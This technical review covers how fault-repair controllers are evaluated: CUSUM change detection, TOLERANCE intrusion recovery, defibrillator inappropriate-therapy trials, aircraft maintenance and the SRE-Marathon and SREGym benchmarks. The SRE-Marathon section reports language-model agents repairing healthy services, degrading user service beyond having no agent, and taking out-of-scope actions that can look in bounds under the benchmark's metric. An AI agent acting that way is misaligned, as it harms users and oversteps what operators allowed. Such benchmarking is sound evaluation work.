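According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors also seem to build up less when a program chooses from a fixed list of actions, as all seven controllers in the digital twin do. When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, errors can grow exponentially, and changing the learning procedure alone can't always prevent it. Errors could therefore build up more in a version of the digital twin where controllers set the exact weight of each sensor.

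### Errors that are too aggressive or too conservative

A mismatch rate doesn't show an operator whether a controller should act more or less. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, address this with a system called ReGuard. They tested it on three learned controllers: Sage, which sets how fast a computer sends data; Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video; and Park, which assigns jobs to servers.

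ReGuard searches for realistic network conditions in which the controller does much worse than the best of several reference methods, mostly established rules, so it doesn't need the optimal policy. In one example, on a fast connection that occasionally lost packets, the controller Sage slowed down sharply after each loss and achieved 94% less throughput than BBR, a widely used method.

ReGuard then looks for the individual decisions responsible. It marks a state as risky only if the controller's shortfall over the whole run exceeds a threshold and the reference method does better from that state. If the network is so poor that every method performs badly, the shortfall is small and ReGuard ignores the case, whereas a plain mismatch rate would still count every disagreement.

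Each risky state gets one of three labels: "back off" if the controller was too aggressive, "push harder" if it was too conservative, and "abstain" if the right correction is unclear. For a repair controller, the first two would correspond roughly to false and missed interventions. ReGuard turns these labels into simple rules that use only measurements the controller already receives, so it doesn't need the reference methods or any hidden information once the controller is in use.

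In the conditions that ReGuard found, Sage fell short of the best reference method by an average of 63.8%, and Park by 43.5%. A first set of rules removed 80% of the gap for Sage, 79% for Park and 85% for Pensieve. The rules also slightly improved performance under normal conditions, whereas retraining the controllers on the difficult cases often made it worse.

Labels for direction are not enough to correct Park's errors. In the difficult conditions, Park sent 76% of jobs to one slow server, although at least one fast server was idle at 98% of its decisions. Because the problem was Park's choice of server, ReGuard also needed rules about which servers to allow. A repair controller that applies the wrong repair to a real fault makes the same kind of error, and telling it to act more or less wouldn't correct it.

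The results also depend on the reference methods. Hè and colleagues prove that the shortfall they measure never exceeds the true shortfall, but it can be too low if every reference method performs poorly. ReGuard would then attribute an avoidable failure to a bad network and leave the controller's action unchanged.

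## Detection delay and its price in false alarms

A mismatch rate doesn't measure timing. In a 20-second run, one second of mismatches could be a single fault that the controller left unrepaired for a full second, or fifty needless repairs of 0.02 seconds each. Detection delay, the time from when a fault begins to when the controller first applies the right repair, distinguishes the two.

A controller can shorten its delay by repairing more often. On a machine with one fault and one repair, a controller that repairs at every step has no delay, because the right repair is already under way when the fault begins. With several faults, the controller can alternate between repairs. In the digital twin of Najafi and Mirzaei, it could cycle through three: reducing the weight of sensor A, re-estimating the plant model and subtracting an offset. The right repair would start within three steps of any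 fault, after 0.04 seconds on average. For a noisy sensor, that is several times faster than any of the study's controllers that act on labels. But this controller would also repair a healthy system at every step, earning an average of −0.27 per healthy step instead of +1.0.

The definition also leaves out repair time, because the clock stops when the right repair begins. This hardly matters in the digital twin, where reducing a sensor's weight fixes the noise in 1.7 steps on average. It matters more in computer security, where different responses to an attack can take different amounts of time (*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, 2026). An average delay can also make a controller look better than it is if the controller misses some faults entirely and the evaluator averages only over the faults it repaired.

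### Quickest change detection

Statisticians have studied the trade-off between delay and false alarms since the 1950s, under the name quickest change detection. A monitor receives observations one at a time, and their probability distribution changes at some unknown moment. The monitor should raise an alarm soon after the change, but seldom before it.

The usual measure of false alarms is the mean time to false alarm, the average number of observations before an alarm if nothing ever changes. Its reciprocal is the false alarm rate, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains.

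Delay can be measured in several ways. Albert Shiryaev treated the moment of change as random, with known probabilities. A monitor can then calculate the probability that the change has already happened, much as the digital twin's belief-based planner does. Gary Lorden made no assumption about when the change comes. According to the history *Beyond boundaries* (2024), his 1971 paper was the first to minimise the worst-case delay while keeping the mean time to false alarm above a chosen level. His worst case covers every possible moment of change and every possible record of earlier observations. Moshe Pollak later proposed a milder version, described in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), that averages over the earlier observations and takes the worst case only over the moment of change.

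In 1954, E. S. Page had already proposed a rule, CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), that does well by Lorden's measure.

1. Start a running total W at zero.
2. For each new observation y, calculate ln[p₁(y)/p₀(y)], where p₁(y) is the probability of y after the change and p₀(y) is its probability before. The result is positive if y is more likely after the change.
3. Add the result to W. If W falls below zero, set it back to zero.
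4. Raise an alarm when W reaches a chosen threshold.

Without the reset in step 3, the total would fall far below zero during a long healthy period, and a later fault would have to reverse that whole decline before the alarm sounded. Lorden showed that CUSUM is close to optimal when false alarms are rare. George Moustakides later proved that no rule with the same mean time to false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM, as *Quickest change detection for UAV-based sensing* (2025) recounts.

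The average amount that one observation adds to the sum after the change, before any reset, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p₁(y) ln[p₁(y)/p₀(y)], where the sum runs over the possible observations.

This is the information per observation, measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). If γ is the mean time to false alarm, the shortest possible delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln γ / D.

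*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that start making things up, explains this formula intuitively. The monitor needs ln γ nats of evidence to raise an alarm, and each observation after the change supplies D nats on average.

Because the delay grows logarithmically as false alarms become rarer, making them ten times rarer always adds 2.3/D observations to it. Halving D, the information per observation, doubles the delay. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay, as when doctors program implanted defibrillators to wait longer before treating. Reducing both false alarms and delay requires better observations or a rule that makes better use of them.

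### The noisy sensor as a worked example

In the digital twin, a healthy system receives a fault label 0.5% of the time, and a system with a noisy sensor receives one 21% of the time. Suppose a monitor checks only whether each label is nominal. A fault label then adds ln(0.21/0.005) ≈ 3.74 to the CUSUM total, and a nominal label subtracts 0.23. While the sensor is noisy, the information per label is

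0.21 × 3.74 − 0.79 × 0.23 ≈ 0.60 nats.

For one false alarm per thousand labels, the monitor needs ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats, so the delay is about 6.9/0.60, or 11 to 12 labels. The other two faults are much easier to detect. Their table entries are for the worst case, in which every wrong label is a nominal one.

| Fault | Share of fault labels | Information per label | Approximate delay at one false alarm per thousand labels |
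|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensor | 21% | 0.60 nats | 11.5 labels |
| Changed dynamics | 80% | 3.7 nats | 1.8 labels |
| Drift | 99.6% | 5.3 nats | 1.3 labels |

The formula is reliable only when false alarms are very rare, but the true figures are easy to calculate when there are two kinds of label. The next table gives them for several rules for detecting a noisy sensor.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Mean delay | Mean time to false alarm |
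|---|---|---|
| Any fault label | 4.8 labels | 200 labels |
| CUSUM, threshold 3.75 | 9.6 labels | about 2,650 labels |
| CUSUM, threshold 6.9 | about 12 labels | about 12,000 labels |
| CUSUM, threshold 7.5 | about 15 labels | about 56,000 labels |
| Two fault labels in a row | 27 labels | about 40,000 labels |

With a threshold of 6.9, the delay is close to the formula's value, but false alarms are about twelve times rarer than the intended one per thousand. They are rarer because each fault label adds a large amount to the total, so the total usually ends up well above the threshold when it crosses it. A designer who can accept one false alarm per thousand can therefore lower the threshold to 3.75 and detect the fault in fewer than ten labels. At that threshold, the rule is equivalent to raising an alarm when two fault labels occur with at most 16 nominal labels between them.

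The last row resembles Najafi and Mirzaei's waiting rule, which also requires the two labels to name the same fault. CUSUM with a threshold of 7.5 detects faults faster than the rule in that row and is less prone to false alarms. A nominal label is weak evidence of health, since a system with a noisy sensor receives one 79% of the time. CUSUM does better because it accordingly subtracts only 0.23 for a nominal label, while the rule in the last row discards its previous fault label and starts again.

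A false alarm rate also needs a suitable unit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* counts false alarms per token (roughly, per word) and notes that this differs from a rate per document by a factor of the document's length. Even one false alarm per thousand labels would mean about one in every healthy 20-second run of the digital twin, if a label arrived at every step.

### Delays in the digital-twin study

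Najafi and Mirzaei measured the average delay for each fault over 1,000 runs per controller.

| Controller | Noisy sensor | Changed dynamics | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.02 s | 0.02 s | 0.02 s |
| Belief-based planner | 0.34 s | 0.05 s | 0.03 s |
| Q-learning | 0.41 s | 0.08 s | 0.05 s |
| REINFORCE | 0.43 s | 0.09 s | 0.06 s |
| Waiting rule | 0.58 s | 0.22 s | 0.08 s |
| Ranking heuristic | 1.04 s | 0.74 s | 0.35 s |
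| No intervention | never | never | never |

Every controller that relies on labels is slowest on noisy sensors. Najafi and Mirzaei recorded the planner's beliefs during a run and found that its belief in drift or changed dynamics rose within one or two observations, while its belief in a noisy sensor rose slowly. The slow rise follows from Bayes' rule. After a long series of nominal labels, the probability of a noisy sensor is about 0.4%. One fault label raises it to only about 16%, because false labels are rare but faults are rarer. A second fault label immediately after the first raises it to about 89%. The planner therefore usually needs two fault labels close together, but only about one in five labels from a noisy sensor indicates a fault.

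If labels arrived at every step, two in a row would take 0.55 seconds on average, close to the 0.58 seconds reported for the waiting rule. The match may be partly luck, because the simulator doesn't update the controllers at fixed intervals.

The ranking heuristic is the slowest controller on every fault, even though it makes by far the most false interventions. The half-second hold is a more likely cause of its 0.35-second delay on drift than poor labels are. The labels identify drift 99.6% of the time, so they can't be the main reason. If the heuristic is in the middle of another repair when the drift begins, the hold delays the right repair by a quarter of a second on average. Lowering a given rule's threshold shortens the delay and causes more false alarms, but a badly designed controller can do worse on both. The heuristic already spends at least 45% of its time on needless repairs,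 but an evaluator who sees only its long delay might conclude that it should intervene more readily.

The formula also helps explain how much the planner gains from more accurate labels. When Najafi and Mirzaei raised the accuracy of noisy-sensor labels, the planner's return improved most between 20% and 60%, and less and less after that. At one false alarm per thousand labels, the formula gives a delay of about 12 labels at 20% accuracy and just under 3 at 60%. Perfect labels for that fault would shorten the delay by only another one or two labels.

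### How certain the planner should be before it repairs

If the system is either nominal, with probability b, or has a noisy sensor, the expected immediate reward is 1.5b − 0.5 for doing nothing and 0.7 − 0.8b for reducing the weight of sensor A. The two are equal at b ≈ 0.52, and below that threshold reducing the weight has the higher expected immediate reward.

In Najafi and Mirzaei's model, concern for future rewards should raise this threshold, because only a missed intervention reduces later rewards. They expect it to lower the threshold slightly. If the controller acts perfectly afterwards, ignoring a noisy sensor for one step loses 1.5 points in total and a needless repair loses 1.1. Repair is then the better choice when 1.5 × (1 − b) exceeds 1.1 × b, or when b is below about 0.58.

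That estimate assumes that the controller learns the true state right after its decision. A controller that sees only labels remains uncertain, but repairing still gives it a higher expected reward at the next step. At b = 0.52, a repair raises the probability of the nominal state to about 0.81, while waiting leaves it near 0.52. If the controller then uses the next label to choose its best action, the expected reward of that action is about 0.76 after a repair and 0.40 after waiting.

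Whether the threshold is 0.52 or 0.58 has little effect on delay in practice. After a long healthy period, one fault label leaves b at about 0.84, which means waiting under either threshold. A second consecutive fault label lowers b to about 0.11, which means repair under either. The quality of the labels affects delay much more.

Hammar and Stadler prove a similar result for computers that may have been hacked. In their model too, restoring a healthy computer doesn't change what happens to it next. The controller should restore a computer when its belief that an attacker controls it reaches

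(1 − W) / η,

where 1 is the cost of a recovery, η is the cost per step of leaving a compromised computer alone, and W is the extra future cost of waiting. If only immediate costs counted, the threshold would be 1/η, the same ratio of repair cost to fault cost that Kreidl derives for the last period of the machine-repair problem. Hammar and Stadler show that W is never negative, so concern for the future can only lower the threshold and bring the recovery forward.

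### An intrusion-recovery system

This threshold is part of TOLERANCE, a system that keeps an online service running while attackers break into some of its computers. Several computers, or nodes, each run a copy of the service, and clients accept an answer only when enough copies agree on it. The service works correctly as long as the number of compromised and crashed nodes stays below a fixed limit.

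Each node's controller runs in a protected part of the machine that the attacker is assumed to be unable to reach. At each step, the controller counts the alerts from an intrusion detection system, weighted by priority, and updates its estimate of the probability that the node is compromised. It then either waits or starts a recovery, which replaces the node's copy of the service with a fresh one. A separate controller for the whole system removes crashed nodes and adds new ones when too few are likely to be healthy.

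The cost of each step is

ηs(1 − a) + a,

where s is 1 if the node is compromised and 0 if it is healthy, and a is 1 if the controller starts a recovery and 0 if it waits. A healthy node left alone costs nothing, a recovery costs 1 whatever the state of the node, and a compromised node left alone costs η. The score therefore penalises both slow recovery and frequent recovery. Hammar and Stadler set η to 2 in their experiments, so that with only immediate costs the threshold would be 0.5.

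They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best policy is to recover when the belief reaches a threshold and otherwise wait. The main condition is that high-priority alerts become more likely during an intrusion. If the operator also schedules recoveries at fixed intervals, the threshold rises as the next one approaches, because waiting does less harm when a recovery is coming soon anyway.

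The threshold form makes good policies much easier to find, because a computer needs to search only over thresholds. For nodes with no scheduled recoveries, one such search found a near-optimal policy in about 12 minutes, while a standard exact method had not finished after 10,000 minutes.

Hammar and Stadler tested the system on 13 servers, which they attacked with ten types of intrusion that exploited weak passwords and known software flaws. A compromised node might take part in the service normally, stay silent or send random messages. Each step lasted 60 seconds, and simulated users generated background traffic. The researchers used 25,000 samples to estimate how many alerts to expect with and without an intrusion. Alerts were the most informative of the hundreds of measurements that the servers collected, because they had the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between normal operation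 and an intrusion.

The experiment compared TOLERANCE with three simpler strategies. One never recovers a node, another recovers every node on a fixed schedule, and the third follows the same schedule but also adds a node when alerts reach twice their expected level. The results are averages over 20 trials that started with six nodes, with scheduled recoveries every 15 steps.

| Strategy | Availability | Steps from intrusion to start of recovery | Recovery frequency |
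|---|---|---|---|
| TOLERANCE | 0.99 | 1.47 | 0.07 |
| Schedule, with added nodes | 0.99 | 5.02 | 0.06 |
| Schedule only | 0.98 | 5.96 | 0.065 |
| No recovery | 0.16 | never recovers | 0 |

Availability here is the fraction of time that the number of compromised and crashed nodes stays within the limit. TOLERANCE and the schedule with added nodes have equal availability, but an attacker keeps control of a node for about five minutes under the schedule and a minute and a half under TOLERANCE. This difference doesn't affect availability as long as the healthy nodes outvote the compromised ones, although an attacker could use the extra time to steal data or prepare further attacks.

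TOLERANCE seems to shorten the delay by timing recoveries better, since it makes about as many as the schedule does. The recovery frequencies differ by 0.01, and each has a margin of error of 0.01. Scheduled recoveries don't depend on alerts, so many go to healthy nodes while compromised ones wait. The recovery frequency includes both necessary and needless recoveries, however, so it doesn't show how many false interventions either strategy makes.

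The schedule's results also depend on how often it runs. With recoveries every 25 steps, the schedule with added nodes takes 6.16 steps to begin recovery and its availability falls to 0.97. With no scheduled recoveries, its availability falls to 0.17. TOLERANCE's figures are the same in all three cases.

### Forged alerts and later versions

Hammar and Stadler warn that an attacker could trigger excess recoveries by setting off many false alerts. The usual guarantees on false alarms don't cover this, because they assume that a healthy system keeps producing observations at its normal rates. In the digital-twin example, if an attacker raised the share of fault labels on a healthy system from 0.5% to 21%, the monitor could no longer distinguish it from a system with a noisy sensor. CUSUM with a threshold of 3.75 would then raise a false alarm about every ten labels instead of every 2,650, with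 no apparent change in its detection delay.

An attacker who can forge enough alerts can reach any threshold, so raising it wouldn't solve the problem. Hammar and Stadler suggest modelling the attacker as an opponent who responds to the controller's policy, but leave this to future work.

A follow-up paper, *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025), addresses a related problem that can arise without an attacker. The normal number of alerts changes with the service's workload and configuration, so a policy that worked well last month may now miss attacks or overreact to harmless alerts. The method computes a basic policy in advance, then adjusts it while the system is running by simulating several steps ahead with an updated model. This adjustment takes seconds on ordinary hardware. The method still assumes that the attacker follows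 a fixed strategy, so it doesn't address an attacker who forges alerts in response to the policy.

The follow-up also changes the cost function. For each node, the cost per step is now

ws(1 − a) + a(1 − s),

where w is the cost of leaving a compromised node alone. A recovery costs 1 only if the node was healthy, and a necessary recovery is free. The score is therefore a weighted count of missed and false interventions. This makes the controller quicker to act. With w = 2 and only immediate costs, it should recover a node when its belief in a compromise reaches 1/3, compared with 1/2 under the earlier cost function with η = 2. Two controllers can therefore have different delays because their designers counted the cost of a necessary repair differently, even if both receive the same alerts and interpret them equally well.

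A score can also include both errors by rewarding good timing directly. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) gives the defender the highest reward for keeping a service running until an intrusion starts and then taking a fixed number of actions to stop it. Acting too early disrupts the service needlessly, while acting too late allows the intrusion to do harm, which the study assumes outweighs the value of the service. A defender who reacts constantly therefore has no detection delay but scores poorly.

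## Measured harm from repairing healthy systems

In Najafi and Mirzaei's digital twin, a needless repair lowers the reward but never disturbs a healthy system. Real repairs can do damage, and people have measured that damage in implanted defibrillators, aircraft maintenance and software agents that operate live computer systems. The defibrillator evidence is the strongest because doctors randomly assigned patients to devices that intervened either more readily or less readily.

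### Inappropriate therapy from defibrillators

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator is a device that monitors the heartbeat and treats two dangerous rhythms. In ventricular tachycardia, the lower chambers of the heart beat too fast, and in ventricular fibrillation they quiver and pump almost no blood. The device can give an electric shock or a burst of rapid pacing, a series of small pulses that may interrupt a tachycardia.

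Like the controllers in the digital twin, the defibrillator has to infer the state from imperfect signals. It relies mainly on heart rate, but rhythms that need no shock can be just as fast as those that do (Fleeman and Aleong, 2019, *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*). The most common cause of a mistaken shock is atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers. A naturally racing heart or electrical noise from a broken lead can also trigger one. Doctors call treatment for anything other than ventricular tachycardia or ventricular fibrillation "inappropriate therapy". It is a false intervention because the fault the device is meant to treat is absent. In two large trials of the early 2000s, the rate of inappropriate shocks was as high as 13% to 17%.

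Doctors used to accept this because they believed that only rapid treatment would prevent sudden death, according to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* (Martini, Kalscheur and colleagues, 2022). The MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, tested that belief on 1,500 patients who had received a defibrillator as a precaution. It randomly assigned each patient to one of three ways of programming the device and followed them for an average of 1.4 years.

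| Programming | Heart rates treated | Total therapies, compared with conventional | Deaths, compared with conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 170 beats per minute or more | – | – |
| High-rate | 200 or more | 82% fewer | 55% lower risk |
| Delayed | 170 or more, after a wait | 68% fewer | 45% lower risk |

In the delayed group, the wait was 60 seconds for rates of 170 to 199, 12 seconds for 200 to 249 and 2.5 seconds above that. Ursaru, Costache and colleagues (2022), who later used the same settings, report these waits in *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*.

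The high-rate group had a hazard ratio (its event rate divided by that of the conventional programming group) of 0.21 for inappropriate therapy and 0.45 for death. The figures for total therapies and for deaths in the delayed group come from *The Defibrillation Conundrum* (Clementy, Bodin and colleagues, 2021), which doesn't mention that the delayed group's lower death rate narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.06). The evidence that waiting saves lives is therefore weaker than the evidence for treating only very fast rhythms.

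### How the four measures would have scored the trial

If an evaluator had measured the fraction of time each patient spent free of dangerous rhythms, all three groups would have scored above 99.99%, and the conventional group would probably have scored slightly higher than the other two. If delayed programming let one tachycardia per year run for an extra 60 seconds, the score would fall by only about two millionths.

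Time alive would have been a better measure, though not a sensitive one. The trial recorded 71 deaths. With about 500 patients in each group, the reported reductions imply roughly 35 deaths under conventional programming, 16 in the high-rate group and 20 in the delayed group. If the deaths were spread evenly over the follow-up, patients in the conventional group were alive for an average of 96.5% of it and those in the high-rate group for 98.4%, so more than halving the risk of death raised time alive by less than two percentage points.

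Comparing the programming by detection delay would have led to the wrong conclusion, because delayed programming waits up to a minute before treating by design, and high-rate programming never treats a ventricular tachycardia of 180 beats per minute.

Even a mismatch rate could have missed much of the problem. If the reference policy is to treat every ventricular tachycardia, each such treatment counts as correct, even though many of these rhythms stop by themselves. The trial also reduced appropriate therapy without worse outcomes. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) interprets this as a sign that many of the slower tachycardias are self-limiting. In a smaller study described by Clementy and colleagues, requiring 30 fast beats out of 40 instead of 12 out of 16 withheld 91% of treatments. At 200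 beats per minute, this change adds only about five seconds to the wait before treatment.

Faults in the digital twin seldom clear on their own, but a tachycardia often does. A reference policy for a defibrillator should therefore depend on both the type of rhythm and how long it has lasted.

### Later trials and practice

Other trials support waiting. In PREPARE, an earlier study with longer detection and less aggressive settings, 9% of patients received a shock in the first year, compared with 17% under older settings. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions* reports that fainting from arrhythmia didn't increase. ADVANCE III randomly assigned patients to devices that required either 18 fast beats out of 24 or 30 out of 40. Fleeman and Aleong report that the longer requirement reduced inappropriate shocks without causing more fainting.

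In an editorial quoted by Stuart in *AHA*, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff drew a general rule from the MADIT-RIT trial of "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He accepted that devices following this rule would miss some important arrhythmias, but judged that patients would still live longer. Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, funded the trial.

Expert consensus guidance followed in 2015 and was updated in 2019, but practice changed slowly. According to Martini and colleagues, doctors reprogrammed 64% of older devices within 20 months of the trial's publication, yet only 2% ended up with the trial's high-rate or delayed detection settings. Doctors may have seen no reason to change a device that had not yet misfired.

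Martini and colleagues then applied one standard protocol to 193 patients at their own clinic and compared them with 254 earlier patients. Inappropriate therapy fell from 2.4% to zero. Mortality was 4.1% (eight deaths) after reprogramming and 3.5% (nine deaths) before, which is too few deaths to confirm or refute the trial's result.

Besides waiting, a device can reduce mistaken shocks by comparing the shape of each heartbeat's electrical signal with a stored example of that patient's normal one. Some models withhold treatment if at least three of the last eight beats match. In a study of devices that combined several such checks with careful programming, patients received inappropriate shocks at a rate of 1.9% a year.

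### Do shocks cause deaths or mark sicker patients?

Patients who receive shocks from an implanted defibrillator die more often than those who don't. In the MADIT II trial, the hazard ratio for death was 3.4 after an appropriate shock and 2.3 after an inappropriate one. *Predictors and Prognostic Significance of Appropriate Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Therapy in Primary Prevention* also found shorter survival among patients who had received appropriate therapy. But a failing heart is more likely to develop the rhythms that trigger shocks, so these patients may already have been sicker.

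The cause of a mistaken shock helps to distinguish between the two explanations. A study of 1,411 patients, described by Fleeman and Aleong, found that shocks triggered by atrial fibrillation were associated with higher mortality, while shocks triggered by a failed lead were not. A failed lead is little indication of the health of the patient's heart, but the shock it triggers is much the same. If the shock itself caused most of the harm, mortality should have been higher in both groups.

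Clementy and colleagues argue that shocks also injure the heart directly. They cite a study in which patients whose hearts already pumped poorly had weaker contractions five minutes after a test shock but recovered by four hours. In another study, of 68 sudden deaths among defibrillator patients, 29% occurred when the heart's electrical activity resumed after a shock but the muscle failed to pump. The study can't show how many of these patients would have survived without the shock, since many had severe heart failure and some were in a fatal rhythm when the device fired.

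MADIT-RIT assigned programming at random, so it avoids the problem of sicker patients. It gives good evidence that conventional programming led to more deaths than high-rate programming, but it doesn't show that shocks caused the extra deaths, because programming also changed how often the devices used rapid pacing.

Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues (2014), in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, tried to explain the reduction in deaths. Their statistical model included both the programming and the therapies each patient received. The hazard ratio for death was 6.32 for appropriate shocks and 2.61 for inappropriate therapy. For patients who received only appropriate pacing it was 1.02, but the confidence interval ran from 0.36 to 2.88, so considerable harm remains possible.

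After adjustment for therapies, conventional programming still had a hazard ratio for death of 2.0 relative to high-rate programming, compared with about 2.2 (1/0.45) without the adjustment. If the recorded therapies explained the extra deaths, the adjustment should have brought the ratio close to 1. The adjusted ratio is uncertain, with a range of 1.06 to 3.71, and adjusting for events that happen after random assignment can introduce bias. Even so, the trial supports a claim about programming much better than a claim about the harm done by each shock.

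Using the hazard ratio of 2.61 to set a fixed penalty for each inappropriate shock in a defibrillator's reward table would treat an association as a cause. The trial allows a direct comparison of three complete policies without assigning a penalty to each shock.

### Aircraft that broke down after inspections

During the Second World War, mechanics in the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command inspected aircraft after a fixed number of flying hours. The biologist C. H. Waddington, who worked on the command's operational research, described the effects in *O.R. in World War 2* (1973). Researchers plotted unscheduled repairs against the hours flown since the last inspection and found that repairs were most frequent just after an inspection and then declined. If inspections prevented breakdowns, repairs should have become more common as the next inspection approached. Waddington concluded that the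 inspections were disturbing aircraft that had been in satisfactory order.

This evidence is more convincing than a comparison of patients with and without shocks because mechanics inspected the aircraft on a schedule rather than in response to existing problems. It was still not a randomised trial, and some of the early repairs may have fixed faults that the inspection had revealed but not corrected.

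According to later retellings, longer inspection intervals and fewer tasks raised the fleet's effective flying hours by 60%. Even if this figure is exact, it does not isolate the effect of fewer inspections, because Coastal Command also reorganised how it planned flying and maintenance.

Coastal Command used a measure similar to state occupancy called serviceability, the share of aircraft ready to fly. Its researchers objected that a squadron could raise serviceability by flying less, since an aircraft on the ground seldom breaks. They preferred to measure how much flying a squadron got from its aircraft and mechanics. Unlike occupancy in the digital twin, serviceability would fall while an aircraft was in the hangar for a needless inspection. But a commander could not tell from it whether the breakdown that followed was bad luck or caused by the mechanics.

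### Parts that fail early

In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), a report for the US Department of Defense, F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines explained why replacing a working part can make a machine less reliable. They compared how the failure rates of aircraft parts changed with age. Only 11% of the items had failure rates that rose with age in a way that might justify a fixed replacement limit. For 68%, the rate was highest when the part was new, then fell and stayed roughly level. A mechanic who replaces such a part on schedule swaps one that has survived this риskier early period for a new one that still has to go through it.

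Suppose a part fails at a rate of 0.3% per hour for its first 50 hours and 0.1% per hour afterwards. A mechanic who replaces it only when it fails will average 1.10 failures per 1,000 operating hours. Also replacing every part that reaches 500 hours raises this to 1.26 failures and uses about two and a half times as many parts. If each failure takes the machine out of service for five hours and scheduled replacements take no time, availability falls from 99.45% to 99.37%, a difference that an evaluator who looked only at availability would barely notice.

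Airlines acted on this reasoning. Nowlan and Heap report that the original maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8 required scheduled overhaul of 339 items, compared with seven for the later DC-10. The two aircraft also differed in design, so the comparison is better evidence of how much maintenance practice changed than of how much the change helped.

Workshops also produce a rough count of needless repairs. When a mechanic removes a suspect unit and it passes every test, the workshop records "no fault found". Such removals are a long-standing problem in aircraft electronics. Each one takes labour, ties up a spare and exposes the aircraft to the risks of a new installation.

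However, removing a unit that later passes its workshop test is not always a false intervention. An intermittent fault may appear only in the cold or vibration of flight, in which case the workshop will return a faulty unit to service. Suppose 40 of 100 removed units pass the test, and the test misses one faulty unit in four. The 60 units that failed are then three quarters of the faulty ones, so 80 units were faulty and only 20 removals were needless. Counting all 40 as needless would double the true figure.

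### SRE-Marathon

Companies have begun to use language models for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) puts a language model agent in charge of a live test service for about 90 minutes. During the first hour, a hidden program injects around 60 faults, and nobody tells the agent when one begins. About six are active at any time, and each fault lasts four to twelve minutes before the hidden program removes it. Some are plausible code changes that pass the service's tests.

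Every two minutes, the agent sees all the alerts so far and can inspect the system, restart parts of it, reverse recent changes or edit the code. For each fault, the benchmark checks in order whether the agent linked the fault to its alerts, found the cause and repaired the fault. A repair counts only if the agent acted on an affected service and the symptoms cleared and stayed clear before the hidden program removed the fault, so the agent gets no credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

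Each completed step earns a third of a point for that fault, and the main score is the average, scaled from 0 to 100. Attempting a forbidden operation, such as reading protected secrets, halves it. Needless repairs don't otherwise lower the main score directly, so two separate measures are more relevant here.

Intervention risk is the share of actions that reach beyond the services affected by the incident the agent says it is treating, or that break a safety rule. Service degradation counts the user requests that fail or take longer than 2.5 seconds:

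D = ∫ min{1, e(t) + ℓ(t)} q(t) dt,

where e is the fraction of requests that fail, ℓ the fraction that are slow and q the number of requests per second. Tian and colleagues divide this by the same total from a run with the same faults and no agent. A result above 100% means that users were worse off with the agent than without it.

Tian and colleagues tested ten methods. They ran nine of them with each of two language models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, neither of which was the most capable model available. The table shows selected results.

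| Method | Model | Main score | Faults repaired | Service degradation | Intervention risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent (groups alerts by fixed rules) | Kimi K2.5 | 41.3 | 1.7% | 92% | 1.4% |
| Runbook (fixed repair for each alert) | none | 33.5 | 2.4% | 111% | 2.8% |
| RAG (one model call per turn) | Kimi K2.5 | 23.5 | 0% | 151% | 1.5% |
| ReAct (model chooses each step) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 16.3 | 0% | 101% | 34.9% |
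| Codex | Kimi K2.5 | 8.1 | 1.1% | 132% | 17.1% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.4 | 2.3% | 86% | 10.4% |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3 | 0% | 81% | 0% |
| ORBIT | Kimi K2.5 | 25.6 | 0% | 93% | no actions |

Seven of the 19 combinations of method and model left users worse off than no agent did, but the degradation figures are too noisy to show that needless repairs were the cause. ORBIT never changed the system with either model, so it should have scored 100% both times, yet it scored 93% and 99%. With Kimi K2.5, a method called OpsMem made only five changes in three runs and scored 124%. The benchmark has only one no-agent recording for each service, so chance differences in that recording affect every comparison.

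With Kimi K2.5, Keep-agent made 69 changes and RAG made 68, of which 46% and 47% respectively were to services with no active fault of their own. A few of these may have been reasonable attempts to relieve a service that depended on a faulty one, so the figures are upper limits on the share of needless repairs. Although the rates were nearly the same, one method had the second-highest service improvement among the Kimi K2.5 agents that acted, and the other had the worst degradation of all. The harm to users therefore depends on what the agent does to healthy services as well as on the share of misdirected repairs, since restarting a spare copy is very different from rolling back a working release.

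Both methods had an intervention risk of about 1.5%, far below these shares. Intervention risk compares an action with the incident the agent names, so an agent that treats an old incident after the fault has cleared can still appear to act within bounds.

The final ten minutes of each run are close to a fault-free test. Fault injection stops after an hour and no fault lasts more than twelve minutes, so none should still be active by then. In that period, RAG and Keep-agent still attempted at least one change per turn on average, or about five per run. Some of these attempts may have been meant to fix lingering symptoms or damage from the agents' own earlier changes. Most of the other agents had nearly stopped acting, although many had also done little while faults were present.

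### SREGym and harmless anomalies

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, released May 2026) gives agents one problem at a time. Each of its 90 problems has at least one real fault, along with added "noise", or brief disturbances that clear up without help, such as a component that crashes and restarts. Two kinds of noise occur every five minutes and last two minutes each. An agent has to work out which symptoms need a repair.

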